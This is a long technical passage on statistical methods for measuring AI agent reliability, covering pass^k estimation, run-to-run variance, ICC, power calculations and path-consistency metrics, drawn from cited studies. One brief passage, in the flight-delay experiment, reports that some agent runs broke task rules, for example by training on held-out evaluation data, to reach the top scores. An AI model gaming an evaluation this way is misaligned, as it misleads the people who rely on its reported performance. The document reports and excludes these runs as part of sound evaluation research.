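Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of accuracy. Before any runs, they treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the estimate for the task is (c+1)/(n+2), so a task that passed four runs out of four gets 0.83 rather than 1. They average these estimates over the tasks and calculate the standard deviation with an exact formula. They use it to build a credible interval (a range that contains the true value with a stated probability), and they don't declare a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method also handles partial credit.

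With equal prior weights, it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues claim that this ranking stabilises after fewer attempts than one based on pass@k or pass^k. They compared 11 models on four maths contests and counted how many attempts per problem were needed before the ranking matched the one after 80 attempts and stopped changing. On one contest this took 44 attempts on average, against about 70 for the best version of pass@k, and on another it took 27 against 49. Models with similar accuracy still need many attempts to rank reliably. In a simulation with 30 problems, 80 attempts per problem put two models with accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% in the right order only 84% of the time.

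The comparison favours accuracy because its reference order ranks models by average accuracy. It shows that accuracy recovers that order with less data than pass^k does, but it can't show that pass^k ranks models badly by reliability. Rankings by accuracy and by reliability can legitimately differ, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the auditing tasks.

The equal-weights assumption also transfers poorly to pass^k. If agent A passes a task eight times out of eight, the assumption gives an expected p⁸ of 9/17, or 0.53, so A's overall pass^8 would be about 32% instead of 60%. Fitting a beta distribution to all the tasks together reduces this problem, because the fit can account for the many tasks the agent never fails.

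### What n runs can't reveal

Pass^k is the k-th moment of the distribution of p. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that success counts from n runs per task determine the first n moments of that distribution and, in general, nothing more. Four runs per task are therefore enough to estimate pass^1 to pass^4, but any figure for pass^5 or beyond depends on an assumed shape for the distribution. Adding tasks makes the first four estimates more precise but doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

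Their paper is about pass@k, but the theorem covers pass^k as well. The counts determine the average of every polynomial in p of degree n or less, including pᵏ when k is at most n. For larger k, Singh and Singh construct pairs of distributions that produce identical counts but different values of pass@k. Swapping success and failure in each pair gives two distributions with identical counts but different values of pass^k.

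A small version of their construction needs only three runs. In it, agent C's success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while agent D has p = 0.211 on half of its tasks and p = 0.789 on the other half.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three runs | 25% each | 25% each |
| pass^3 | 25% | 25% |
| pass^4 | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| pass^8 | 11% | 7.5% |
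| pass^32 | 3.0% | 0.03% |

Running a million tasks three times each could not distinguish C from D, although C is about 120 times as likely to pass a task 32 times in a row. One exception is when every task passes either all of its runs or none, however many tasks the experimenter adds. Then p can only be 0 or 1, and pass^k is the same for every k above 1.

The number of attempts needed for a precise extrapolation varies between problem sets. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what an experimenter with far fewer attempts, but unlimited problems of the same kind, could conclude about 1,000 attempts. For a Llama model on competition maths, 16 attempts per problem showed only that between 0.003% and 7.6% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. On easier school maths, 16 attempts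 were enough to put the share between 0.2% and 0.5%.

They also found a beta forecast that was badly wrong in relative terms. It predicted that 0.001% of the school maths problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the data implied about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one very hard problem among 127, which a smooth curve can't represent. This doesn't contradict the results of Tironi and colleagues, who measured error in percentage points, because an error of 0.2 points is very small on that scale. The equivalent for pass^k is an agent that is almost perfect on one task and unreliable on many others. A beta forecast of its pass^1000 might be within a percentage point of the true value but wrong by a factor of 100.

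### A bound that needs no model

Singh and Singh give a simple bound on how much failure can remain after more attempts than the experimenter made. The pass^k bound below is derived from theirs by swapping success and failure.

Let q be pass^n and let k be larger than n. Write X for pⁿ, so that pᵏ equals X^(k/n). An average accuracy of m puts pass^k between mᵏ and m, and the same reasoning applied to X, whose average is q, gives

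q^(k/n) ≤ pass^k ≤ q.

If half of the tasks pass all 8 runs, pass^32 is between 0.5⁴ = 0.06 and 0.5, before sampling error. The lower end applies if every task has the same success rate per run, about 0.92, and the upper end applies if half of the tasks never fail and the rest never succeed. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass^8 is about 0.40 to 0.60, which widens the range for pass^32 to 0.025–0.60.

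Using accuracy (pass@1) as well raises the lower bound on pass^32, because the chance that the next run succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did, never falls as the streak gets longer. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 0.69 and a pass^8 of 0.44 on the auditing tasks, so each added run multiplied the figure by 0.938 on average. Its pass^32 must then be at least 0.44 × 0.938²⁴, or about 9%, compared with 4% from the simpler bound. The upper bound is still 44%.

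### When runs aren't independent

All of these formulas assume that the runs of a task are independent and that p stays constant. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work, and Singh and Singh exclude them from their theorem. The directions of bias given here therefore follow from the arithmetic, not experiments.

Outages that affect several runs at once make the pass^k estimate too high on average. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake but relies on a service that is down one day in ten. Over eight runs on separate days, it succeeds every time with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If all eight runs happen on the same day, they all succeed nine times in ten and all fail otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.90. Running every task once a day for eight days removes the bias. But an outage then affects every task run that day, so adding tasks no longer shrinks the error as the formula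 predicts.

Caching also raises pass^k. If a server answers a repeated request with a stored response, the later runs are copies of the first, and pass^k equals single-run accuracy. Agent B's pass^8 would appear to be 60% instead of 1.7%. Caching only part of the work, such as search results, raises it less. The higher figure is correct for a deployed agent that will receive the same requests through the same cache.

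Memory carried between runs can bias the result in either direction. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts that build on earlier ones, such as repairing code after seeing an error message. An agent that keeps useful notes succeeds more often in later runs, so its score overstates how well it would do starting fresh. A wrong note, or an order that an earlier run cancelled in the database, makes the score too low. Memory that leads the agent to repeat its first approach, right or wrong, makes the runs more alike and raises pass^k even if accuracy stays the same.

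A model update halfway through the experiment makes the estimate too low for the new version if the update improved reliability, and too high if it reduced it. In either case, the estimate is on average below the midpoint of the two versions' own scores. If p rises from 0.6 to 1 after four of eight runs, pass^2 is 0.36 for the old version and 1 for the new one, with a midpoint of 0.68, but the estimate averages 0.63 because many of the pairs of runs it uses combine a run from each version.

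*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation formula that counted the unit tests of one program as separate runs. A program that passed 4 of its 10 tests got a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passed 2 of 5 got 1.0, although each program came from a single run.

Dependence between runs of the same task also makes the exact variance formula unreliable. Its result is usually too small, because eight similar runs contain less information than eight independent ones. A bootstrap over tasks still gives a fair margin of error because it keeps each task's runs together, but the interval will be centred on a biased score.

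## Variation between identical runs: causes, size and calculation

An agent can get different results when it repeats a task because of variation in the model or in what surrounds it: tools, websites, a simulated user and the grader. Together, these sources of variation move scores on common benchmarks by several percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that developers announce.

### Where the variation comes from

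A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token. If the temperature is above 0, the software running the model then draws one at random, so two runs can draw different tokens from identical probabilities. The model uses the chosen token to calculate the next probabilities, so one difference affects everything after it, including the commands an agent runs and the output it gets back.

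At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs that have received the same text can differ only if their computed probabilities differ. These probabilities do differ, because computers round numbers. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the last digits of a probability, and these digits determine which token is picked when two are almost equally probable.

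Thinking Machines, an AI company, attributes the changing order to varying load on the server, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows that the main cause is not the common explanation, that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them unpredictably. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gives exactly the same result each time. A forum summary with the same title reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. With software whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Whoever runs the server can therefore remove this source of variation, but a customer can't.

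The agent's environment also changes from run to run. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow or unstable responses from outside services, limits on how often the agent may call them, and the scaffold's rules for retries and timeouts. Their experiments counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow website could cause a failure even when the agent would have answered correctly. Simulated users also add variation, and in τ-bench this is deliberate.

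Graders that are language models can vary too. Mustahsan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to compare answers with a reference and expected its inconsistency to be minimal, but didn't test this. If a grader randomly fails some correct runs, pass^k drops, just as it does when a simulated user makes errors.

### Ten runs of 500 software repairs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the size of the variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs and feature requests from public software projects, in which unit tests check the agent's changes. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. This produced 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

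Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on software tasks. Devstral-2 is a larger model built for such tasks. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote, while R2E-Gym has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points, in brackets.

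| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

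The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap would have been larger with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other experiments. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two laboratories that each ran the same agent once would have about a one-in-three chance of reporting scores more than 2 points apart.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any of the six combinations, and it was higher for four. Ten runs give a standard deviation accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so the increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the stability people expect from this setting. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Experimenters who lower the temperature to get repeatable results may therefore worsen the agent's performance without reducing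 the variation between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. With nano-agent, the first difference came within the first 1% of the trajectory. With DeepSWE-preview, it came at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature only delayed the difference.

In one task, the agent had to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop over its pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run planned to search for the class and the other planned to check Django's source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory,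 found the right place and passed.

In this example, a trivial difference came before opposite outcomes, but that doesn't prove that token 94 caused the failure, since the runs had many later chances to go right or wrong. Early splits are often harmless. Devstral-2's runs also separated almost immediately, yet its pass^5 with nano-agent was 49.1%, against an accuracy of 63.5%. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was much less consistent, with a pass^5 of 15.5% and an accuracy of 34.4%.

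The results cover one benchmark and three open-weight models, none of them among today's strongest. Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's context, whereas many deployed agents use compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The experiment also didn't include longer tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because small differences have more time to grow. That is plausible, but a longer task may also give the agent more chances to notice and correct mistakes.

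### Between-task and within-task variance

The scores from repeated runs vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder for the agent than others, and the agent's results differ when it repeats the same task. Statisticians separate these with the law of total variance. For pass/fail scores,

between-task variance = the variance of p over the tasks

within-task variance = the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks.

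The between-task and within-task variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the agent's average accuracy. Agents with the same accuracy therefore have the same total variance, but how it divides depends on their consistency. Agents A and B both have a total variance of 0.24. Agent A always solves the same six tasks in ten, so all of its variance is between tasks. Agent B has p = 0.6 on every task, so all of its variance is within tasks.

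An agent between these extremes might run each of 100 tasks five times, with p = 0.9 on half of the tasks and p = 0.3 on the other half. Its accuracy is also 60%. Each p is 0.3 away from the average, so the between-task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-task variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

As with pass^k, the margin of error on the 60% is larger if the score should apply to other tasks as well. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, on the benchmark's tasks only, from generalized accuracy, on all tasks of the same kind. For benchmark accuracy, only the within-task variance counts, so the standard error is

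√(0.15/500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

For generalized accuracy, the between-task variance comes in as well, divided by the number of tasks:

√(0.09/100 + 0.15/500) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

Counting the 500 runs as 500 separate tasks, the mistake that Milletarì and Kundu simulated, gives a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points. This is too large for the fixed benchmark and too small for the wider population of tasks. It would be correct for generalized accuracy if the agent had run once on each of 500 different tasks.

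In practice, the p's are unknown, but the larger standard error is easy to estimate. It is the standard deviation of the 100 tasks' observed success rates, divided by √100. Estimating the smaller one requires at least two runs per task, because it depends on the variation between runs of the same task.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question.

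### When to add runs and when to add tasks

The table applies these formulas to the same agent with different designs.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, all tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 50 runs each | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
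| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |

If a company's agent will only ever do these 100 jobs, extra runs are enough to make the estimate of its average accuracy precise. If the jobs are a sample of a larger workload, runs beyond the first few add little precision, because even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 3.0 points. It is then better to add new tasks than more runs. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the same rule, which is to use every available task before adding runs. The rule applies to the precision of average accuracy, not to measures of consistency.

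Adding tasks reduces the standard error less if the tasks resemble one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the within-task variance. In his example, a model answers true/false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its between-task variance is 1/12 and its within-task variance is 1/6. If temperature 0 made the model fully repeatable, it would always get half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The within-task variance would fall to 0, but the between-task variance would triple to 1/4, so the total would stay the same and extra runs could no longer reduce any of it.

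### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total variance:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

For the agent in the example, it is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Agent A has an ICC of 1 and agent B has an ICC of 0. With pass/fail scores, the ICC follows from accuracy and pass^2 alone, because pass^2 is the average of p²:

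ICC = (pass^2 − m²) / (m − m²).

Medical researchers have long used the ICC to check whether repeated measurements of a patient agree. Mustahsan and colleagues proposed it for AI agents and measured it with 64 runs per question. Their main test was GAIA, a set of short-answer research questions at three levels of difficulty. They gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The last column of the table gives the chance that two runs of the same question have different results, which is twice the within-task variance, calculated from their published figures.

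| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o. At level 3, GPT-5's ICC was about twice as high, yet its runs disagreed twice as often. GPT-4o's runs agreed more often because almost all of them failed. Its rare successes were mostly luck, since after one success, the next run succeeded only about a third of the time, against 79% for GPT-5. "More consistent" is therefore a fair description for a user who wants successes to repeat, but it is misleading for the runs as a whole.

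On FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight models (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.496). The disagreement rate also shows GPT-5 to be less consistent here, at about 18% compared with 13% for GPT-4o with search. This comparison used only 50 questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues follow a medical guideline that calls an ICC below 0.50 poor, but a reliable agent can have an ICC that low. If an agent has p = 0.98 on every task, two of its runs agree 96% of the time and its pass^8 is 85%, yet its ICC is 0, the worst possible value, because its tasks don't differ in p. The ICC of an agent that never fails is undefined (0/0) because its results have no variance.

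The choice of tasks also affects the ICC. Adding 100 impossible tasks to the 100 in the worked example raises the ICC from 0.375 to 0.64, even though the agent hasn't changed. **The ICC describes an agent and a set of tasks together, so it can't rank agents tested on different benchmarks, and even on the same benchmark it should appear beside accuracy and pass^k.** It is most useful for planning an experiment, because extra runs make the score much more precise only when the ICC is low.

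Many calculations of the ICC are too high because they estimate the between-task variance from the success rates observed on each task. Those rates differ partly by chance, even if every task has the same p. With n runs per task, their variance is on average

between-task variance + within-task variance / n.

In the worked example with five runs, the variance of the observed task means is 0.09 + 0.15/5 = 0.12, so the ICC is about 0.44 instead of 0.375. For the agent with p = 0.98 on every task, it would be about 0.17 instead of 0. The remedy is to subtract the within-task variance divided by n from the variance of the task means before calculating the ratio.

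Mustahsan and colleagues' printed formula lacks this correction. They report that GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.38 with four, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64, and they advise at least 32 runs for such tasks because the estimate settles only then. Omitting the correction would by itself make the estimate fall from about 0.48 to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 for the same numbers of runs, so most of the reported fall seems to come from the formula. With the correction, fewer runs might be enough, although estimates from two or three runs would still be noisy.

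The same division of variance works for partial scores and for groups other than tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific software on four tasks in astronomy and genomics. They tested 432 configurations that differed in the model, time limit, instructions and other settings, and ran each one five times per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46%. The configurations were deliberately very different, with some agents given a full recipe for the task and others given no help. The run-to-run share would probably be much higher for developers comparing two similar versions of an agent.

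### Comparing two agents

If two agents each ran on their own random set of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If both ran on the same tasks, the formula doesn't account for the fact that a hard task usually lowers both scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Miller instead recommends using paired differences, which are calculated by subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's on each task. The average of these differences is the estimated gain. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

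Suppose a new version of the agent in the worked example has a p 0.05 higher on every task, so its accuracy is 65%. With five runs of each task for both versions, the unpaired standard error of the gain is 4.9 points, so a 5-point gain looks like noise. The paired standard error, which requires the results for each task but no extra runs, is 2.4 points, so the same gain is just significant at the 5% level.

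Pairing also changes the advice about runs and tasks. The variance of a paired comparison is

(variance of the true differences between tasks + the two within-task variances / n) / number of tasks.

Similar agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so the difference between their scores varies little from task to task, and most of the remaining variation is between runs. Extra runs of existing tasks are therefore almost as good as new tasks for comparing such agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs was typically larger than variation between tasks. On HumanEval, the 164 Python problems used to test Codex, an unpaired comparison of two models at 50% accuracy can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces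 it to between 2 and 4.

When each agent has run only once per task, McNemar's test, which the previous section applied to pass^4 scores, does the same job. If the first agent alone passed b tasks and the second alone passed c, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Say that on 500 tasks a new agent passes 60 that the old one failed, and fails 40 that the old one passed. Its score has risen by 4 points, but the statistic is 19²/100 = 3.61, so the gain isn't quite significant. A hundred disagreements may sound like evidence of a real change, but two runs of the same agent can produce as many. The standard deviation of 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym implies that two of its runs would disagree on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks.

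McNemar's test requires one result per task from each agent. Entering five runs of 100 tasks as 500 pairs would repeat the mistake of treating runs as independent, so experiments with repeated runs should use the paired differences.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a gain of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues treat each run of the whole benchmark as one measurement. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true gain. Each agent then needs

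n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point gain needs 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)² = 8.8, or 9 runs. A 1-point gain needs 35.3, or 36 runs, because halving the gain quadruples the number.

On SWE-bench Verified, 9 runs for each of two agents means 9,000 attempts at a task, and 36 runs means 36,000. The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ. For a 1-point gain, it would be 8 at the lowest σ in the study (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8). Using a smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the number of attempts. With 100 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, σ would be about 3.4 points, and a 2-point gain would need 45 runs per agent, or the same 9,000 attempts.

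These figures are for a gain on the 500 tasks themselves. Whether one agent is better at software repair in general is a harder question, because σ doesn't include the choice of tasks. Miller's formula does, and it gives the number of tasks needed as

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the true differences + the two within-task variances / n) / Δ².

His example has two models whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and no run-to-run variation. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 tasks and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, these assumptions give the differences a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the answer should be 727. Even so, 500 tasks would be too few for that comparison, however many times the agents ran. Two versions of the same agent would usually have a much higher correlation,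 so comparing them would take fewer tasks.

### Fifty-two runs of a single task

A team that wants an agent for one job has no other tasks to average over, so run-to-run variation affects it in full. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied this case with current open-weight models. The agent received working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve it. The researchers then measured the resulting model's AUC on a million flights that the agent had never seen. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting code scored 0.715.

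The experiment covered six agents, each combining one of three scaffolds with one of two models, and ran each agent 52 times. The agents' average scores lay between 0.736 and 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was larger, at 0.0107. Grading added almost nothing to this variation, since rerunning the training with the same delivered code changed the score by only about 0.0002. The variation also includes the effects of any server changes the hosting companies made during the experiment.

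Comparisons based on a few runs were therefore unreliable. When the researchers drew three runs from each of two agents with the same model and compared the averages, the agent that was worse over all its runs came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They used nearly the same power calculation as the one above and found that detecting the largest difference between two scaffolds would take 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with another. These numbers are probably too low, because the researchers picked the largest gaps after seeing the results, and such gaps tend to be partly luck.

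Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 was a bigger change and easier to detect. It raised the average by 0.0091, which was seven standard errors over about 150 runs of each model. A team that ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

The seven highest scores came from runs that broke the task's rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and the figures above exclude them. Once a team has rejected such runs, a few attempts are enough to get a better result, but not to rank the agents. Keeping whichever of three runs scored highest on the evaluation data raised the median final score from 0.741 to 0.749.

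All of these scores come from flights in 2006, the same year as the evaluation data the agents used. On flights from 2007, the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060, but the spread between the six agents fell much further, to 0.0021. By the researchers' formula, detecting the gap between the best and worst agents would take about 130 runs of each on the 2007 flights, compared with 20 on the 2006 flights.

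## Whether the agent takes the same path each time

Two runs of a task can both pass and still differ in ways that matter to the people who rely on the agent. Suppose an airline's agent handles the same refund request twice, making four tool calls each time.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | check identity | read booking | read policy | issue refund |
| Run 2 | read booking | read booking | issue refund | check identity |

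The customer is who she claims to be and the policy allows the refund, so both runs leave the database in the same correct state. A grader that checks only that state passes both. An auditor would accept only run 1, because in run 2 the agent issued the refund before verifying the customer's identity and never read the policy. A different path can also cost several times as much, or have side effects that the grader doesn't check, such as a second email to the customer.

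### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton separately measured the consistency of results, paths and costs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model ran five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

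The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, so the results may not hold for other scaffolds. They also warn that running models at temperature 0 may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use, but the SWE-bench Verified experiment in the previous section showed no such gain in consistency.

### Outcome consistency

If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

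(2p − 1)² = 4p² − 4p + 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A task's score is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Both refund runs passed, so p = 1 and the score is 1. If one had failed, p would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.

An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. The score equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree. On the hardest GAIA questions in the previous section, GPT-4o would therefore get 0.82 and the far more accurate GPT-5 only 0.62.

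With few runs, the score is also too high on average, for the same reason as the plug-in estimate of pass^k. Agent B, with p = 0.6 on each task, should score 0.04 but averages 0.23 with five runs per task. With the same number of runs, an agent that passes each task half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0.

### Path and resource consistency

The researchers compare paths in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. In run 1, each of the four actions makes up a quarter of the calls. In run 2, reading the booking makes up half, the refund and the identity check a quarter each, and reading the policy none. Call these sets of shares P and Q, and their average M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far P and Q are from M:

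JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The JSD is 0 when the runs have identical action shares and 1 when they have no action in common. Here M is 0.375 for reading the booking, 0.125 for reading the policy and 0.25 for each of the other actions. The first sum is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125) = 0.104, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375) = 0.208. Adding half of each gives a JSD of 0.156, so the action-type consistency is 1 − 0.156 = 0.84.

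The other comparison uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes three edits: deleting the identity check at the start, replacing "read policy" with "read booking", and adding an identity check at the end. Dividing by the length of the longer run gives 3/4, so the order consistency is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. With more than two runs, both scores are averages over all pairs of runs.

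Resource consistency covers quantities such as cost, time and number of calls. For each one, the researchers divide the standard deviation over a task's runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is

exp(−average CV).

They use only successful runs, so that failures that end early don't distort the figure. If run 1 cost 4 cents and took 20 seconds, and run 2 cost 6 cents and took 60 seconds, the standard deviations are 1 cent and 20 seconds. The CVs are 1/5 and 20/40, their average is 0.35, and the score is 0.70.

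If the comparison uses only tool names, the arguments an agent passes to a tool don't affect any of these scores, so a $50 refund and a $500 refund would count as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore treats tool names and arguments as separate layers, and hypothesizes that names repeat far more reliably than arguments.

### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency in all of the models. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public results page for 13 agents, lists outcome scores from 0.31 to 0.77, but these don't seem to come from the formula above. Every score on the page is a multiple of 1/26, as it would be if it were the share of the 26 tasks on which all runs agreed. Two agents score 0.65, which the formula can't produce from 26 tasks and five runs.

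Readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and the page probably still uses the old method. If so, the least consistent agent had mixed results on 18 of the 26 tasks, and the most consistent agent on 6. Under the formula now in the paper, the least consistent agent would score between 0.34 and 0.56, and the most consistent between 0.78 and 0.85.

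Weak agents often get high consistency scores. On τ-bench, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has the second-highest outcome score (0.69), ahead of one with 80.8% accuracy (0.65). No number of successes in 130 runs gives 32.1%, so the weaker agent probably had fewer runs than the others, which would also raise its score. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three agents with the highest overall consistency have accuracies of 34.7%, 20.0% and 28.1%.

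The researchers describe the paths as consistent in "what but not when", meaning that agents choose similar types of action in every run but vary the order. On τ-bench, the action-type scores average 0.85 and the order scores 0.74. However, the order score can never be higher than the action-type score, because any change in the mix of actions also requires edits to the sequence.

The size of the gap isn't clear evidence of reordering either. If run 2 had been identical to run 1 except for a second "read booking" in place of "read policy", the scores would have been 0.84 and 0.75, almost exactly the τ-bench averages, with no reordering. A fairer test would compare the edit distance between two runs with the smallest distance possible given their different mixes of actions.

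Resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Consistency scores on τ-bench ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, meaning a typical standard deviation of 16% to 26% of the mean. The five most consistent agents on GAIA scored 0.66 to 0.69, or about 37% to 42% of the mean. GAIA agents search the open web, so some of this variation comes from which pages they find. Costs were less predictable on harder questions, where Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions.

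Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs differ more. Another possible explanation is that a small model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The researchers give repeated failure as the likely reason some models' outcomes were more consistent on harder GAIA questions.

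Run length may also matter. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and found more distinct action sequences on tasks that took more steps, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. Comparing small and large models on tasks where they have similar success rates and run lengths would help separate these explanations.

### Three possible causes in computer-use agents

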